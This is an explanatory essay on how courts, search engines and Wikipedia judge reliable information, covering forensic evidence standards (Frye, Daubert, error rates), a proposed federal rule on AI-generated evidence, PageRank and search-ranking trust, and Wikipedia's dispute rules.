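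Nobody had measured how often fingerprint examiners made mistakes. In 1892 the scientist Francis Galton estimated the chance of two fingers having the same print at about 1 in 64 billion, but his figure was for complete, clear prints. A print from a crime scene is often a smudged fragment, and an examiner has to judge whether it is similar enough to a suspect's to call a match. Examiners can get this wrong even if every fingerprint is unique, just as people mistake strangers for friends although no two faces are alike. Yet for decades examiners told juries that their method, properly applied, had an error rate of zero.

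### *Frye* and the lie detector

Courts were much less willing to admit lie detector evidence. James Frye, on trial for murdering a doctor in Washington, DC, had confessed and then withdrawn his confession. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from the psychologist William Marston, who had measured Frye's blood pressure during questioning and concluded he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused, and the appeal court agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923), an opinion of about two pages. It held that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that Marston's had not done so among physiologists and psychologists. Other courts seldom cited *Frye* at first, but by the 1970s general acceptance was the main American test for new scientific evidence.

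Judges can apply this test without understanding the science, because they only have to find out what the experts think. But the answer depends on which experts they ask. Marston's lie detector test failed because the court asked scientists who did not make a living from it. Courts usually asked fingerprint examiners whether fingerprinting worked.

The modern lie detector, or polygraph, records breathing and sweating as well as blood pressure. Most American courts still exclude the results or admit them only if both sides agreed to the test beforehand, and in 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a complete ban in military courts. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) and found 57 usable studies, most of them of low quality. The studies suggested that the test can distinguish lies from truth "well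 above chance, though well below perfection" when examiners ask about a specific incident and the people being tested have not learned how to beat it.

The council was much more critical of using the polygraph to screen employees. Suppose 10,000 people work for an agency and 10 of them are spies. By the council's calculation, a test that catches 8 of the spies will also fail 1,598 innocent people, so only 0.5% of those who fail are spies. If the examiners require stronger signs of deception, so that only 41 people fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass.

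A criminal trial is a more favourable setting for the polygraph. The same test will fail 80% of liars and 16% of truthful suspects, so if half of those who take it are lying, about five in six of those who fail will be liars. Courts had other reasons to refuse it. A defendant could take several tests in private and reveal only the one he passed, and judges worried that jurors would let a machine decide whom to believe. Still, by 2003 scientists had at least a rough measure of the polygraph's accuracy but almost none for fingerprints, which courts had been admitting for 92 years.

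### DNA profiling and *People v. Castro*

The British geneticist Alec Jeffreys invented DNA profiling in 1984, and American courts began admitting it three years later. Laboratories compared the lengths of certain DNA fragments, which appeared as dark bands on film, and estimated the chance of a coincidental match. If a profile has four features and each occurs in 1 person in 20, the chance that a random person has all four is 1 in 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 1 in 160,000.

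This multiplication is valid only if the features are independent, which may not be true within a small ethnic group. The result also does not account for laboratory mistakes. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons between different people, the chance of a false match is at least 1 in 1,000, however rare the profile is.

Few defence lawyers raised such problems until Joseph Castro went on trial in the Bronx for killing Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter. The testing company Lifecodes reported that blood on Castro's watch was Ponce's, and put the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in 189 million. The geneticist Eric Lander, testifying for the defence, found that Lifecodes had broken its own rule for matching bands and had dismissed awkward bands as contamination. Experts from both sides then met without the lawyers and signed a joint statement that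 the data were too poor to support a conclusion.

In *People v. Castro* (1989), the judge accepted DNA profiling in general but also considered whether the laboratory, Lifecodes, had followed the accepted method in this case, a question *Frye* had not addressed. Lifecodes had not followed it, so the judge barred the prosecution from telling the jury that the blood was Ponce's. Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that it was. Lifecodes had reached the correct conclusion, but its testing was too unreliable to support it.

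The challenge led to better laboratories. The FBI's working group issued guidelines in 1989, the National Research Council reviewed the method in 1992 and 1996, and federal law introduced quality standards and regular tests of analysts. Geneticists argued in scientific journals about how to allow for differences between ethnic groups. In 1994 Lander and Bruce Budowle of the FBI, who had been on opposite sides, jointly declared that the dispute was over. DNA profiling had come out of university biology, so many scientists with no stake in convictions knew enough to criticise it, whereas fingerprinting had few such critics because it had grown up inside police departments.

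DNA testing also gave lawyers a way to check other kinds of evidence, because once a test showed that a prisoner was innocent, they could go back and see which testimony had been wrong. Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld, one of Castro's lawyers, read the trial transcripts of 137 people whom DNA later cleared. They reported in 2009 that forensic analysts for the prosecution had given invalid testimony in 60% of these trials. The figure cannot be generalized to all trials, because the study covered only convictions already known to be wrong.

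### *Daubert* and its five questions

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, had caused their sons' limb defects. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had found no link. The families' eight experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier studies. Lower courts excluded their testimony under *Frye*.

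In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence of 1975 had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, required judges to decide for themselves whether a method was reliable. The court suggested five questions for judges to consider, none of them decisive. In 1999 it extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony. Most states now use some version of *Daubert*, though some, including New York and Illinois, keep *Frye*. The table applies the five questions to the three techniques as they stood in about 2003.

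| *Daubert* question | Fingerprints | Lie detector | DNA profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has anyone tested it?** | Hardly at all | Yes, mostly in weak studies | Yes |
| **Have scientists reviewed and published it?** | Little on accuracy | Yes | Yes, extensively |
| **What is the error rate?** | Unknown | Substantial | Coincidences very rare, laboratory errors harder to measure |
| **Do standards control its use?** | Few, with no national minimum of matching points | Some, but practice varied | Yes, national ones |
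| **Is it generally accepted?** | Yes, among examiners | Disputed among psychologists | Yes |
| **Did courts admit it?** | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |

If judges had applied the questions strictly, fingerprints would have been in more trouble than the lie detector.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the *Daubert* ruling, feared that it would turn judges into "amateur scientists". A 2001 study gave his concern some support. Of the 400 state judges Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed, only about 4% showed a clear understanding of what an error rate is. Judges had better questions to ask under *Daubert* than under *Frye*, but little scientific training to help them answer.

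### Measuring the errors

In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because his fingerprint seemed to match one on a bag of detonators from the Madrid train bombings. Three FBI examiners had agreed on the match, and so did an expert the court appointed for Mayfield. Spanish police then identified the print as an Algerian man's. The later examiners had known the first one's conclusion, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

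In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Academies concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link a trace to one person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. They dismissed claims of a zero error rate as implausible. They recommended taking crime laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors and setting up an independent federal institute, which Congress never created.

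In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) went further, and argued that when a method depends on an examiner's judgement, the only way to establish that it works is to give many examiners samples whose source the researchers know, and count the mistakes. Two studies had done this adequately for fingerprints.

| Study | False matches | Measured rate | Could be as high as |
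|---|---|---|---|
| **FBI-backed study, 2011** | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| **Miami-Dade police study, 2014** | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |

The last column allows for the possibility that a study found few errors by luck. PCAST decided that fingerprint comparison was valid but that jurors should hear these rates, which were probably higher than jurors expected. It found only one suitable study of matching bullets to guns, with a false-match rate of 1 in 66, and wanted more studies before calling the method valid. It found no good evidence that dentists could identify people from bite marks.

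How much these error rates matter depends on the other evidence in the case. The figures here assume that an examiner always recognises a true match. If the other evidence gives a 50% chance that the suspect left the print, a reported match raises this to 99.7% at an error rate of 1 in 306, and to 95% at 1 in 18. If the other evidence gives only a 1% chance, the match raises it to 76% at the lower error rate and 15% at the higher one. A reported match therefore adds strong support to a case that is already good, but can be a poor basis for a case when there is no other evidence.

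The forensic profession and prosecutors rejected much of this. The FBI complained that PCAST had invented its own criteria for validity and ignored many published studies. The National District Attorneys Association made similar objections, and Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on admissibility. PCAST asked for the studies it had allegedly missed, and said that none of those it received changed its conclusions. In 2021 the Justice Department published a longer reply, which denied that studies of PCAST's preferred type were the only way to validate a method.

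Critics of the error rates had a better case. As many as 35 of the 42 mistakes in the Miami study may have been clerical, and excluding them lowers the error rate to about 0.7%. Working laboratories also have a second examiner check each match, and in the FBI-backed study independent checks would have caught all six false matches. This argument holds only if the second examiner does not know what the first decided, and in Mayfield's case the second examiner knew. An average error rate can also hide large differences between examiners. In a 2025 study of 156 examiners by Austin Hicklin and colleagues, 0.2% of the comparisons between prints from different people ended in a false match, and one examiner made most of these errors.

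### Why judges kept admitting weak methods

In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled in *United States v. Llera Plaza* that fingerprint examiners could point out similarities between two prints but could not tell the jury that the same finger had made both. Prosecutors asked him to reconsider and produced results from the FBI's own tests. The FBI's examiners almost never failed them, but a former Scotland Yard examiner testified that the tests were so easy his staff would "fall about laughing" at them. Pollak reversed himself in March. He still thought that nobody had properly measured the error rate, but he saw no evidence that it was too high.

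Other judges treated a century of use in court as a test that fingerprints had passed. But a trial does not reveal who left a print, so a conviction based on a match is no evidence that the match was right. Each ruling also made the next one easier, because judges could cite it instead of examining the science again.

Money and procedure also affected which evidence courts admitted. Most criminal defendants cannot afford an expert, and most plead guilty before a judge considers the evidence. In a 2000 study of reported cases, the law professor Michael Risinger found that companies defending civil suits usually succeeded when they challenged opposing experts under *Daubert*, while criminal defendants usually failed.

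Many judges also left the problem to the jury, admitting doubtful testimony on the theory that cross-examination would expose its faults. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the judges and lawyers who draft the federal rules amended Rule 702 in 2023 because of this practice. The rule now states that the side offering an expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements.

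The judges had some reason to admit fingerprints, because excluding them altogether would have deprived juries of evidence that is usually right. A better solution was to limit what experts could claim, as some courts have begun to do. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled in *Abruquah v. State* that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury that bullets came from one particular gun.

### Proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence

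Rule 702 already applies to an expert who relies on an AI tool. Papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describe two cases in which courts used the usual standards to reject such evidence. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a damages expert in a patent dispute could not explain how one program had scored the patents. In *Matter of Weber*, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge entered one prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different value each time.

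It is unclear whether Rule 702 covers AI output that reaches the jury without an expert. For example, a police officer who runs a photograph through facial recognition software and reports the result may know only which button to press. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would require "machine-generated" evidence to meet Rule 702's reliability standards if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

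The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. Above the Law noted that plaintiffs' lawyers and companies' in-house lawyers, who rarely agree, both objected. Some critics saw no need for the rule. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 was enough and that the new rule addressed speculative future problems. One witness had searched the case law and found nobody offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (testimony in U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because the witness's finding covers generative AI but not facial recognition, and evidence that nobody challenges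 may not appear in the case law.

Most commenters agreed that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that the phrase literally covers a computer printout. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the group also argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. For example, a lawyer might read the rule as permission to replace an expert with a program that the other side cannot cross-examine.

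The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026, and it now refers to "artificial intelligence". The side offering the evidence must establish that it:

- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

That side must also give the other reasonable notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests with a low error rate. The definition of AI is still broad, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

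The explanatory note seems to draw on experience with fingerprint and DNA evidence. It tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the tests resembled its use in the case. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude that answer, though studies that establish a low error rate can justify admitting it. PCAST had proposed much the same for human examiners, whose judgements are also hard to inspect.

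Rule 707 may fail to keep out unreliable AI evidence, because it borrows its standards from Rule 702, which failed to keep out weak forensic methods. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, responds that courts are already applying those standards well to AI, and cites cases such as *Jackson* and *Weber*. But both were civil disputes, in which judges have generally been stricter. The harder test will be a criminal case in which the prosecution offers AI output as evidence and the defendant cannot afford an expert to examine it.

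That test may come before any rule does. The committee decided in May not to publish the new draft for comment until it had heard from technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

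The committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with deepfakes, which raise a separate problem because the side offering them claims they are genuine recordings. Under a working draft of another rule, 901(c), anyone who called a recording an AI fake would need some evidence of it. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was probably authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a policy lawyer from OpenAI told the meeting she did not expect science to provide a way to detect AI images. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had seen anyone challenge a recording as a deepfake, though Brinsa points out that the figure leaves out fakes nobody questioned.

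Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead fill the gap by extending the hearsay rule to AI, along with its exceptions for statements that courts have reason to trust. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he observes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would normally keep it out. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with a program.

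Ontario has been less hesitant. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November.

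## Search engines, 1998 to 2026

A search engine gives people a ranked list with no explanation, whereas a judge who admits a new kind of evidence has to explain why. Few users look past the first ten results. The company that ranks the pages usually did not write them, so a user may trust the ranking, the pages or both.

### How PageRank works

In the mid-1990s people found websites through directories that editors compiled by hand, such as Yahoo's, or through search engines that looked for matching words. The directories grew slowly, and the search engines returned a lot of junk. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, two doctoral students at Stanford, described a prototype called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They complained that one popular engine answered a search for "Bill Clinton" with a joke of the day, and that only one of the four leading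 commercial engines could find its own page when someone searched for its name.

Google also matched words, but it sorted the matching pages partly by a score called PageRank, which adapts the academic practice of counting citations. Each link to a page counts as a vote for it. A vote is worth more if the page that casts it has a high score of its own, and a page that links to several others splits its vote equally between them. In a web of *N* pages, the score of page A is

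PR(A) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T. The damping factor, *d*, is usually 0.85. (Brin and Page left out the division by *N*, which makes the scores add up to the number of pages instead of to 1.)

The formula describes somebody who surfs the web at random. At each step the surfer follows a link on the current page 85% of the time, and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

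Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Then

- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × [PR(A)/2 + PR(B)]

Each score depends on the others, so the computer starts with equal scores and applies the equations repeatedly until the numbers settle.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
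| **1** | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| **2** | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| **3** | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| **Final** | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Pages A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores almost twice as high because it receives C's whole vote, while B receives only half of A's vote.

Brin and Page call PageRank a measure of "citation importance" and do not claim that it measures truth. A link shows only that somebody thought a page was worth pointing to, perhaps to mock it, and a popular mistake can collect more links than its correction. People also often link to a page because they found it through someone else's link, so their judgments aren't independent, rather like those of the disciples of Goldman's guru. Still, in 1998 most people who linked to a page thought it was useful, so links were a reasonable guide to what other people would find useful.

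Brin and Page thought Google gave better results than its competitors, but their paper includes no study of users. They invited readers to try it instead. Trying it was a fair test for simple searches, because someone looking for the White House website knows at once whether the first result is right. It could not show whether the first result for a disputed medical question was accurate.

### Why people click on the first result

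Users soon came to treat a high rank as a sign of quality. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which American students answered ten questions with Google while a camera tracked their eyes. Some saw the results in their normal order, some with the top two swapped, and some with the whole page reversed. The students strongly preferred links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant. Those who got the reversed results looked harder but found fewer of the answers.

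*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), by most of the same researchers, gives more detail. None of the 22 students who took part suspected that anyone had changed the results. On average they clicked on the result in position 2.66 when the order was normal and 4.03 when it was reversed, so they did notice that something was wrong with the top results. The clearest evidence of trust comes from the top two links, which the students looked at about equally often. Independent judges had rated which of the two was more relevant. Students who chose just one of the pair picked the more relevant link 34 times out of 36 when it was the upper one, but only 9 times out of 24 when it was the lower one.

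In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (2008), Keane, O'Brien and Smyth report a similar result from 30 science students in Dublin. Google's top result received 70% of first clicks in its normal place but only 10% at the bottom of the list. The researchers doubt that trust explains this, and suggest that people may read down the list and stop at the first result that seems good enough. O'Brien and Keane had earlier found that people favoured the top items even in a plain text list of results. Both explanations could be partly true, and either way the ranking determines much of what people read.

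Clicking on the first result was usually sensible. When Keane and his colleagues showed a separate group of students the results in random order, the group's ranking agreed closely with Google's. The students who unknowingly saw the results in reverse order were relying on Google's good track record.

The effect may not be the same for everyone. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated Pan's experiment in 2016 with 25 German students. Position still affected where the students looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. When the results were shown in reverse order, about half of the students found and clicked Google's top result at the bottom of the page. However, most were studying library science or related subjects and may have been taught how to search. The Benton Institute's *Students trust high Google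 search rankings too much* reports that 102 first-year students at Northwestern University paid little attention to who had written the pages they opened.

Surveys found a similar level of trust among the public. In a 2012 survey by the Pew Research Center, 73% of Americans who used search engines said that most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy, and 66% called search engines a fair and unbiased source. In 2015 the public relations firm Edelman asked well-educated people in 27 countries which sources they trusted for general news and information. Search engines came first with 64%, followed by traditional media with 62%. These categories overlap, because a search for news often leads to a newspaper, so some of the people who trusted search engines more were probably using them to read the traditional press.

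One explanation is that people learn to trust search engines on easy questions and carry that trust over to hard ones. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is nearly always right. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) argues that this experience teaches people to believe top results on open questions too, such as which brand of guitar is best. Investors had made a similar mistake when they carried their trust in credit ratings over from simpler investments to mortgage securities.

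### Whether rankings can change votes

If people trust the top search results, a search company could influence an election by changing which pages come first. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, tested this in five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine to read more about them, and chose again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some participants saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw pages favouring a rival first.

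The paper's summary reports that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". The German computer scientist Katharina Zweig thinks this greatly exaggerates the effect. In *Watching the watchers*, she reworks the numbers from the first experiment, in which Americans chose between two Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about.

| Ranking favoured | People in group | Votes for that candidate before | Votes after |
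|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate A** | 34 | 8 | 22 |
| **Candidate B** | 34 | 23 | 24 |
| **Total** | 68 | 31 | 46 |

Epstein and Robertson measure the increase in the total, which is 15 out of 31, or 48%. But a search engine can favour only one candidate at a time. Here, favouring A gained A 14 votes and favouring B gained B just one, so the combined figure describes neither case. Zweig shows that with three candidates the measure can exceed 100%.

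The experiment in India was more realistic, because it took place just before a real election and the 2,150 participants knew the candidates. The biased rankings increased the favoured candidate's support by 2% to 4% of all the voters in the group. Epstein and Robertson's own measure gave 10.6%. They got close to 20% by leaving out people who had turned against the favoured candidate, on the assumption that a search engine could identify them and show them something else. Epstein has often said that rankings can shift 80% of undecided voters in some groups. That figure comes from one of many subgroups, and anyone who checks enough small groups will find a large effect in one of them by chance. Zweig still accepts that a shift of 2% to 4% could decide a close election.

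Even the smaller figure may not apply outside the laboratory. The participants voted immediately after one short session, whereas real voters hear about candidates for months, including from television, friends and the candidates themselves. The mock engine also sorted its pages from the most favourable to the least. The experiment could measure the effect of such a ranking, but not whether any company had used one. Robertson and other colleagues later studied real Google searches during the 2018 and 2020 US elections (*Nature*, 2023). They found that people's politics had little to do with how much partisan or unreliable news Google showed them, and more to do with which results they chose to open.

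Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, reply that most political influences can be countered, as when a candidate answers an attack advertisement with another. But one company handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China, so nobody could easily counter a bias in its rankings. They also cite evidence from the 2015 study that the few people who noticed the bias moved even further towards the favoured candidate. Their argument is a good reason to monitor search results, but it isn't evidence of manipulation.

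Epstein and Li used the same method on other topics, with people who said they had no strong views on them. In an experiment about whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 246 people saw biased rankings. The number who agreed with the side the ranking favoured rose from 124 to 155. Epstein and Li report this as a 25% increase, but the net change of 31 people is about 13% of the 246, which is still a substantial effect for a change in the order of the pages.

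### Searching to check false news

Teachers and librarians often tell people to check a doubtful story by searching for it online. Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2023 as *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In the first, Americans judged whether news articles less than 48 hours old were true. The researchers encouraged some participants to search for more information before answering, and compared all the answers with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Searching made people 19% more likely to believe a false or misleading article. The effect also appeared with articles that were months old, which fact-checkers had had time to investigate.

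To find out why, the researchers asked participants in the last experiment to install a browser extension that recorded their search results. The increase in belief was concentrated among people whose searches had returned low-quality sources. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", search terms for which few reliable pages exist. One of the misleading articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Reputable news organisations write about famine but have no reason to use the phrase "engineered famine", so a search for it mostly returns pages by people who believe the claim.

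The way people searched made this worse. When they pasted in the false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. People looking for independent confirmation often found copies of the same story or others from similar sites, which looked like confirmation but added almost no evidence.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from little-known sites, so the study does not show that searching is generally harmful. The study looked at current news, where reliable pages may not exist yet, so its results are weak evidence about searches for settled facts such as the boiling point of water or the date of a battle. Searching is most likely to mislead people about new and disputed claims, which are also the ones they most need to check.

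### Manipulated rankings and human raters

As more people relied on rankings, a high rank became more valuable to sellers. Brin and Page knew of companies that specialised in manipulating search engines, and hoped that links would be harder to fake than words. But a website owner can create links too. Suppose the owner of page B in the three-page web adds two pages, D and E, which link only to B, and replaces B's link to C with links to D and E.

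| Page | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| **B** | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| **C** | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| **D and E** | – | 0.21 each |

B moves from last place to first, although nobody else has changed their opinion of it. On the real web, people built "link farms" of thousands of such pages. Others coordinated their links for fun or politics. From 2003 a search for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography, because so many bloggers had linked to it with those words. Google changed its method in 2007 to stop such pranks. In 2011 *The New York Times* found thousands of suspicious links that had helped the department store J. C. Penney to the top of the results for "dresses" and "area rugs". Penney denied any involvement, and Google pushed its pages far down the list.

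In these cases Google checked whether links were genuine, not whether pages were accurate, so a false page with genuine links could rank highly. That began to change in December 2016, when the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in *The Observer* that the top result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page on the neo-Nazi site Stormfront that listed reasons to think it did not. This was also a data void, because historians rarely write pages that ask whether the Holocaust happened, while deniers often do. Google at first replied that showing a page did not mean endorsing it, which was true but did little to help people who trusted the first result. Within weeks it changed its ranking system, and the page dropped in the results.

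Google also changed its instructions to its quality raters, the thousands of contractors who assess its results. It has published their full guidelines since 2015. Brin and Page's prototype had a simple version of this rating system, in which a "trusted user" could score results and the developers could see how a change to the formula would affect those results. When Google's engineers propose a change today, raters compare results from before and after it. They judge the quality of each page and how well each result meets the searcher's needs. Their scores help Google decide whether to adopt the change, but a bad score does not directly lower a page's rank.

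In its guidelines, Google tells raters to consider a page's expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, and in 2022 it added first-hand experience. The standards are stricter for pages that could affect someone's health, money or safety. In 2017 Google told raters to mark down hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories, and estimated that about 0.25% of its billions of daily searches returned offensive or clearly misleading content.

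The raters come closer to testing accuracy than anything else Google has described in public. Under the guidelines, they mark down pages on medical and similar topics that contradict well-established expert consensus. But most raters are not experts, so they have to look up an author's credentials and what others say about a website, much as Goldman advises laypeople to. They can catch a page that denies the Holocaust or recommends bleach as a medicine. Where experts disagree, raters have no consensus to check against and can judge only whether the source seems respectable. Google does not publish figures on how often its top results are accurate, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system works.

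### The right to be delisted

In Europe, people can ask a search engine to stop showing certain pages about them. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, objected that a search for his name brought up two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts. The notices were accurate, but he had settled the debts long before. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to remove such links from searches for a person's name if the information was inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public had a strong interest in finding it. The newspaper could keep the notices on its website.

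The right to ask for links to be removed from search results gives people some control over a ranking that can affect their lives as much as a credit report. It is mostly not a right of correction, because the information can be true. Google decides each request first, and people who disagree can go to a regulator or a court. Google has refused to remove about half of the links requested. Critics argue that a private company should not weigh privacy against the public's right to know, often without hearing from the publisher.

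In a later case, the main issue was accuracy. Two managers of an investment group asked Google to remove links to articles that criticised their business and, they said, contained false claims. Google replied that it could not tell whether the articles were true. In December 2022 the same court ruled that a search engine must remove a link if the person provides enough evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate. The person does not need a court judgment first, but Google does not have to investigate the facts. The rule therefore covers obvious errors, while links to disputed claims stay up unless a court settles the dispute. It also does not cover errors about history or medicine, because no individual has the right to have those removed.

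### The antitrust cases

Two years before Google began selling advertisements, Brin and Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". In their prototype, one of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a company selling phone advertisements could justify showing it. They also warned that a search engine could raise the results of friendly companies and lower those of competitors, and that even experts would find this hard to detect. They wanted a competitive search engine that was transparent and run by academics.

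In 2017 the European Commission found something like the bias they had described. It fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service at the top of the results while demoting competing services, the highest-ranked of which appeared on average only on the fourth page. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. The case concerned fair competition, so the Commission did not need to decide which service's prices were most accurate.

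In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google handled about 90% of American searches, and in 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to Apple, Samsung and others, mostly to be the default search engine on their phones and browsers. Mehta also called Google "the industry's highest quality search engine" and accepted that it had earned people's trust. Google therefore owed its authority partly to its quality and partly to these payments. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because people who never change a default have not compared it with the alternatives.

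In 2020 Google studied what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and concluded that it would not lose revenue. This finding matters especially for anyone who hopes that competition will keep a source honest. Unhappy subscribers to Ochs's *New York Times* could cancel, but most people who were unhappy with Google had no obvious alternative.

Mehta announced remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement, but banned exclusive contracts. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, and later limited default contracts to one year. In a 2019 article reprinted in *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), Epstein had gone further and argued that Google's whole index should be public. Google appealed in January 2026, and the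 Justice Department, which had wanted Google to sell Chrome, appealed the next month.

The remedies could make it easier to build a rival search engine, or an AI system that answers questions directly, as Google's summaries now do above its search results. People could then switch if a search engine was slow, full of advertisements or bad at finding the White House website. If it misled them about a medical treatment, they would be much less likely to switch, because few of them would find out.

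## Wikipedia, 2001 to 2026

Google's first result is often a Wikipedia article, written by volunteers who mostly use pseudonyms and are not asked about their qualifications. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started the site in 2001 because their earlier encyclopedia, Nupedia, had put every article through a long expert review and published only about twenty in its first year. By 2021 the English edition had more than 40 million registered users, of whom nearly 140,000 were active editors. Instead of looking up the initials under an article, as readers of *Britannica* could, Wikipedia's readers can follow a footnote to the published source and see every earlier version of the page.

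### How editors settle a dispute

Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check a statement against a published, reliable source. Another rule forbids original research, so editors cannot add their own discoveries or conclusions, even correct ones. The neutrality rule requires them to present all the significant views in reliable sources, fairly and in proportion. Editors who are strangers with no shared training might never agree about what is true, but under these rules they only have to agree about what the sources say, which Goldman would call a secondary question.

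Suppose the article on homeopathy, a form of alternative medicine, begins by calling it pseudoscientific. An editor changes this to say that scientists disagree about whether it works, and cites an association of homeopaths. Somebody who watches the page will probably revert the change, which takes one click and restores the old wording. If the first editor puts the change back and the other removes it again, they are in an edit war. An administrator can block anyone who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours.

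The two should then argue on the article's talk page, which anyone can read, and the old wording normally stays in place while they do. The first editor may say that newspapers and scientists are biased against homeopathy. The other may reply that the association has an interest in the answer, and cite reviews of clinical trials. If they can't agree, either can ask the whole community to comment, or take the question to a noticeboard, where editors who have never worked on the article discuss whether the source is reliable. An uninvolved editor then decides whether the discussion reached a consensus, and gives more weight to arguments based on the rules than to the number of people on each side.

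If the first editor ignores the result, administrators can block them. English Wikipedia had about 1,000 administrators in 2021, and candidates for the role generally need the support of 75% of the editors who vote. The worst disputes go to the Arbitration Committee, which editors elect by secret ballot. The committee rules on editors' conduct and leaves the wording of articles to others, but it can ban an editor from an entire subject, which may settle the wording too.

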